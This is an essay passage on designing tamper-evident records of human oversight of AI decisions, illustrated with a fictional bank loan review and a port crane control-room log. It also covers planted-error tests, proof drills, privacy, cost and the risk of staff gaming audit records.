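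A screenshot would preserve what the officer saw but would also copy the applicant's personal data into another file. The bank could instead store the versions of the screen layout and data, along with a hash of the displayed text, then rebuild the screen and check it against the hash. The record should list the documents the officer opened separately from those she could have opened.

Next come her means of intervening. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, distinguishes five modes of human authority:

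- approving every action beforehand
- approving only escalated actions
- interrupting at any time
- taking over control
- reviewing afterwards

The loan officer works in the first mode, while the remote crane operator at the port can interrupt or take over. The mode describes only how oversight is arranged, so the record should also state which buttons were active and when a test last confirmed that "override" stopped a refusal.

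*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters. The record therefore also has to show whether the software held back the refusal and when the refusal took effect.

### Action, effect and later entries

The action needs a reason and a type chosen from a fixed list. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which concerns people who correct AI-generated descriptions of data, recommends that software reject any intervention that lacks a named reviewer, the model and prompt versions, or a rationale. The bank applies the same rule to confirmations.

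The effect gets its own entry because it occurs later, and head office might reverse the officer's decision before the letter goes out. Under Solozobov's scheme, nobody may alter a record once the software has sealed it with a hash, so a complaint or correction becomes a new entry that refers back to the original decision. A shared application number lets an investigator retrieve all the entries together.

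Finally, the integrity data consist of a running entry number, the hashes, a signature and a timestamp from outside the bank. The entry number helps reveal gaps, since a log that jumps from 50118 to 50120 is missing an entry. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* also suggests database permissions that let users add entries but not change or delete them.

```
ILLUSTRATION: oversight record for application 4711, 12 May 2028

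1  DECISION: what did the officer decide on?
   Application        4711, version 2, loan of €18,000
   System             loan system 3.4, settings 27
   Recommendation     10:14:05, refuse (score 571, cut-off 600)
   Review rule        all recommended refusals go to an officer

2  OVERSEER: who acted, and was she competent?
   Person             officer 64, signed in with card and PIN
   Role               loan officer, answers for this decision
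   Competence         course 15, passed 3 April; group test 9, 4 May

3  AUTHORITY: was she allowed to decide this?
   Grant              88, refusals up to €50,000, 1 March to 31 August
   Checked            10:14:17, against register updated 10:14:00

4  DISPLAY: what had she seen?
   File open          09:51 to 10:12
   Opened             application form, payslips, bank statements
   Not opened         credit report
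   Screen at 10:14    layout 12: "refuse", score, low income, short employment

5  MEANS: could she have decided otherwise?
   Mode               approval required; refusal held until she acts
   Active buttons     confirm, override, return, escalate
   Time allowed       until 15 May, 17:00
   Override test      2 May, stopped a test refusal

6  ACTION: what did she do, and why?
   Note               10:08, "Second loan in March statement, not on form"
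   Action             10:14:17, confirm
   Reason             cannot afford repayments

7  EFFECT: what happened to the application?
   Entry 50164        16:00, refusal letter sent

8  LINKS: which rules applied, and what followed?
   Lending rules      version 6, 1 May to 30 June
   Escalation         none; available route: credit manager 12
   Entry 51342        3 July, applicant complains
   Entry 51390        10 July, credit manager 12 reverses refusal:
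                      second loan repaid in April, as credit report shows

9  INTEGRITY: has anyone altered the record?
   Review entry       50119, with hash of entry 50118
   Signature          officer 64's key
   Outside timestamp  12 May, 11:00
```

### Putting the investigator's questions to the record

The investigator who opened the two-line log had five questions. The new record answers them as follows:

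| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Officer 64, who signed in with her card and PIN |
| On what authority? | Grant 88, which covered the amount and was in force |
| Having seen what? | The form, payslips and bank statements, then the recommendation with two reasons; she did not open the credit report |
| Under which policy version? | Version 6 of the lending rules |
| With what power to decide otherwise? | A working override button, on a refusal that the software held until she acted |

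If the bank withdrew grant 88 on 10 June, an investigator who checked only current permissions in July, and not the dates, might wrongly conclude that the officer had no authority.

The twelve seconds also look different now that we know the officer had the file open for 21 minutes before the recommendation appeared. She might have been away from her desk for some of that time, but in her note she mentions a second loan that isn't in the system's two reasons, so she had probably read the March statement.

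Her review was still not good enough. The applicant had repaid the second loan, and the credit report would have shown it. The record is therefore evidence that supervision took place and that it failed, probably because she skipped the credit report. If other officers also skip it, the bank could display it automatically.

No record of what happened can show whether the officer would have refused the loan without the system's recommendation. An applicant who argued that the decision was really automated would want to know. The note suggests that she had doubts by 10:08, but the recommendation may have persuaded her to refuse. The bank could reduce this uncertainty in future by asking officers for their own view before it displays the recommendation.

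### Oversight that leaves no click

The loan software waits for an officer, so every review ends in a click. Much supervision, such as the crane operator's, has no point at which the person must act. Solozobov's compulsory field would read "override occurred: false" whether the operator watched carefully, missed an alarm or was absent.

A log for the port therefore has to cover periods of duty as well as actions:

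```
ILLUSTRATION: crane control room, 12 May 2028

08:00   operator 12 signs on      cranes 1 to 4; stop control tested
09:14   crane 3, sway warning     operator 12 opens camera 3
09:15   crane 3, decision         no action: load steady
10:40   crane 2, brake warning    shown on operator 12's main screen
10:41   crane 2, no response      software alerts supervisor 5
10:43   crane 2, stopped          supervisor 5
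12:00   operator 12 signs off     nobody signs on; cranes keep running
12:25   operator 17 signs on      cranes 1 to 4
```

At 09:15 the operator decides to do nothing. Gaube and colleagues treat this as one possible result of an overseer's assessment, alongside overriding an output or halting the system. Recording the decision distinguishes it from a lapse. The operator needs a quick way to record it, because filling in a long form after each harmless warning would distract from the cranes.

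Between warnings, the log records only that operator 12 was on duty with working controls, which is not evidence of attention. Planted warnings can test whether operators remain alert. Asking them to press a button every ten minutes would be weaker evidence, because they could do it without paying attention to the system.

The software has to create an entry for the missed alert when the expected response does not come. The entry at 10:40 also shows where the warning appeared. If it had appeared on a second screen among thirty other warnings, the port would have a design problem as well as an inattentive operator. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can scapegoat individual overseers, so the record should preserve the conditions the operator worked under.

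Software can easily record an overseer's absence if it has a record of when one is required. An investigator can compare the duty periods with the hours of operation and find that the cranes ran without an overseer from 12:00 to 12:25. A log of actions alone would show only that nothing happened during the lunch break, so the absence would go unnoticed.

### Attaching group test results to single records

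The record of application 4711 links to the entry for "group test 9", a planted-error test. The entry lists the date, the system version, the kinds of planted error and the results. Suppose ten officers each reviewed 20 planted unjustified refusals and together caught 160 of the 200, or 80 percent. They also reviewed correct refusals and overrode 1 percent of them.

The link helps an investigator decide how much weight to give a confirmation. With e again as the share of wrong recommendations, and c and o as the shares of wrong and right ones that officers override, the probability that a confirmed recommendation is wrong is

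e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − o)]

If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, the test results imply that an officer's confirmation reduces the chance of error from 5 percent to about 1 percent (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9405)). If the officers overrode 5 percent of recommendations at random, the chance of error would stay at 5 percent, and their confirmations would provide no information. Both calculations assume that the planted errors resemble real ones.

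The 80 percent catch rate is an average for the team. Eight officers who caught every planted error and two who caught none would also produce 160 out of 200. The bank should therefore check for large differences between officers, though with 20 cases each it could identify only extreme ones. An investigator should not treat the 80 percent as officer 64's own catch rate or as proof that she was careful on 12 May.

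Test results also become outdated. Janssen gives the validation of banks' internal models a half-life of 12 months, and at that rate a test would keep 71 percent of its weight after six months. A software update could make the test irrelevant immediately, so the link includes the system version. If the bank moves to version 3.5, later records should list the officers as untested on that version until they take a new test.

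### The proof drill

A bank may have a good format and still be unable to produce a complete record when someone asks for one. In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed a way to find out in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A proof drill works much like a fire drill:

1. Someone picks one recent case in which an AI system's output changed a consequential step.
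2. A team from several departments assembles a limited packet of evidence by a deadline. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, with the deadline depending on the risk.
3. An independent reviewer tries to follow the case from beginning to end.
4. The organisation treats each gap as a weakness in its controls, makes someone responsible for fixing it, and repeats the test.

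The packet has four parts. The first is a timestamped record of the input, the output, any human edits and the action taken. The second describes the system in use at the time, including its version, instructions and settings, and who approved any important changes. The third traces the main inputs to their sources. The fourth identifies who was responsible for review and escalation, what checks took place and what changed afterwards.

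Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints, some of them about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can supply an ethics statement and a chart of its governance structure, but no record that connects the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final priority. The reviewer has to rely on the firm's explanation.

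The Regulatory Review presents a failed drill as a sign that something needs repair, though failing does not prove wrongdoing. Regulators could use drills in routine examinations or after a complaint, since asking for one case takes much less work than auditing a whole system.

Testing one case also provides little evidence about the rest. If a tenth of a bank's records are unusable, a single random drill has a 10 percent chance of finding one. Twelve monthly drills have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). These figures assume random selection, so someone outside the department that keeps the records should choose the cases at random.

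The four parts also leave out some of what the loan record contains. They cover who reviewed the case, but do not expressly include whether that person's authority was valid, what the screen displayed or which buttons worked. Northbank would probably fail because its shared branch account does not identify the reviewer. A bank that could name its reviewers might pass without showing that they had any power to disagree. An examiner could close this gap by adding the investigator's five questions to the request.

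### Privacy and surveillance at work

A manager could use the loan record to rank officers by speed, because it times each step of a review. Janssen lists surveillance among the risks of his own format, because its linked entries expose users and applicants as well as decisions. He also acknowledges that the format conflicts with the GDPR's data minimisation principle, which limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, but he does not settle how to resolve the conflict.

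Solozobov replaces reviewers' names with pseudonyms and sensitive inputs with hashes by default. The bank could keep the list of pseudonyms separately, open it only for a complaint, audit or investigation, and bar line managers from using the records to rate individuals. It could also record only what bears on a decision, including which documents the reviewer opened but not every keystroke. Pseudonyms give little protection in a branch with three loan officers, so restrictions on access and use matter more there.

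Officers also benefit from the record. If "override" had been inactive on 12 May, the record would show that officer 64 could not have stopped the refusal. Without the record, the bank could blame her for it.

### The cost for small firms

Storage costs very little. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes, so 1,000 refusals a month would need at most 20 megabytes. Staff time costs more. If each officer's note took 30 seconds, 1,000 notes a month would take more than eight hours. Building the software and maintaining the register of authority would probably cost even more.

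Janssen estimates that hiring one of the biggest accounting firms to help would cost €500,000 to €2 million a year, far more than many small lenders could pay. He proposes relief for firms with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. Such a firm would replace some monitoring records with a written explanation of what evidence is missing, why producing it would be disproportionate, and what the firm does instead.

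A supervisor can suspend this relief during an investigation, but that will not bring back data that nobody recorded. It is therefore better to save money on data that the firm can reconstruct later, which does not include the contents of the screen.

To save effort, Solozobov proposes keeping full records only for high-stakes decisions and much shorter ones for the rest. A loan refusal should count as high-stakes, since the shortest record could leave out the officer. Small lenders could also share the cost by buying software that creates the records automatically, because the supplier would have to build that function only once.

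### Records made for auditors and reviews that wait for a timer

Once staff know what auditors look for, they can supply it. In the Commission's forum, Mototsugu Shiraki points out that people can rewrite a rationale afterwards to fit the outcome. Solozobov says the fields in his own schema would gradually stop matching real practice, as other documentation does.

The loan record has some protection against this. Software fills in most of the fields, and the officer's note is timestamped before the recommendation and sealed before the complaint. Auditors can also look for patterns across records. If 400 refusals contain the same sentence, the officers are probably pasting it. Polished records alongside a poor result in a planted-error test would be a stronger warning, because good wording does not help an officer catch an error.

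Officers who wait out a 60-second minimum review time would also leave a cluster of reviews lasting just over a minute in the bank's records. Genuine differences between cases would be unlikely to produce that cluster.

The bank's own targets may be the cause. If it requires at least 60 seconds per review and also expects 60 reviews an hour, its officers have no extra time for a difficult case. An auditor should compare the two numbers before accusing officers of waiting for the timer.

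### Fixing a format too early

Researchers still know little about how people supervise AI at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most discussion is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A compulsory record format could therefore entrench today's guesses about how supervision works. The loan record assumes one officer, one recommendation and one decision, so it would not suit an engineer who supervises several AI agents for a whole afternoon. Janssen accepts that the effects of such formats become harder to reverse once supervisors depend on them.

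Waiting also means permanently losing any evidence that nobody captures in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to standardise a small core of fields and leave the rest open. The core could cover the person, their authority, what they saw, their options, the action and its effect. Banks, hospitals and ports could add their own fields, as Solozobov's schema allows, and each record would include its format version.

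Janssen also suggests recording what a format cannot represent and periodically reviewing whether its categories are still justified. Officers could record actions that fit no category under an "other" option with a line of text. If they chose it for a fifth of their actions, the list of action types would no longer fit the work, and whoever maintained the format could use those entries to improve the list.
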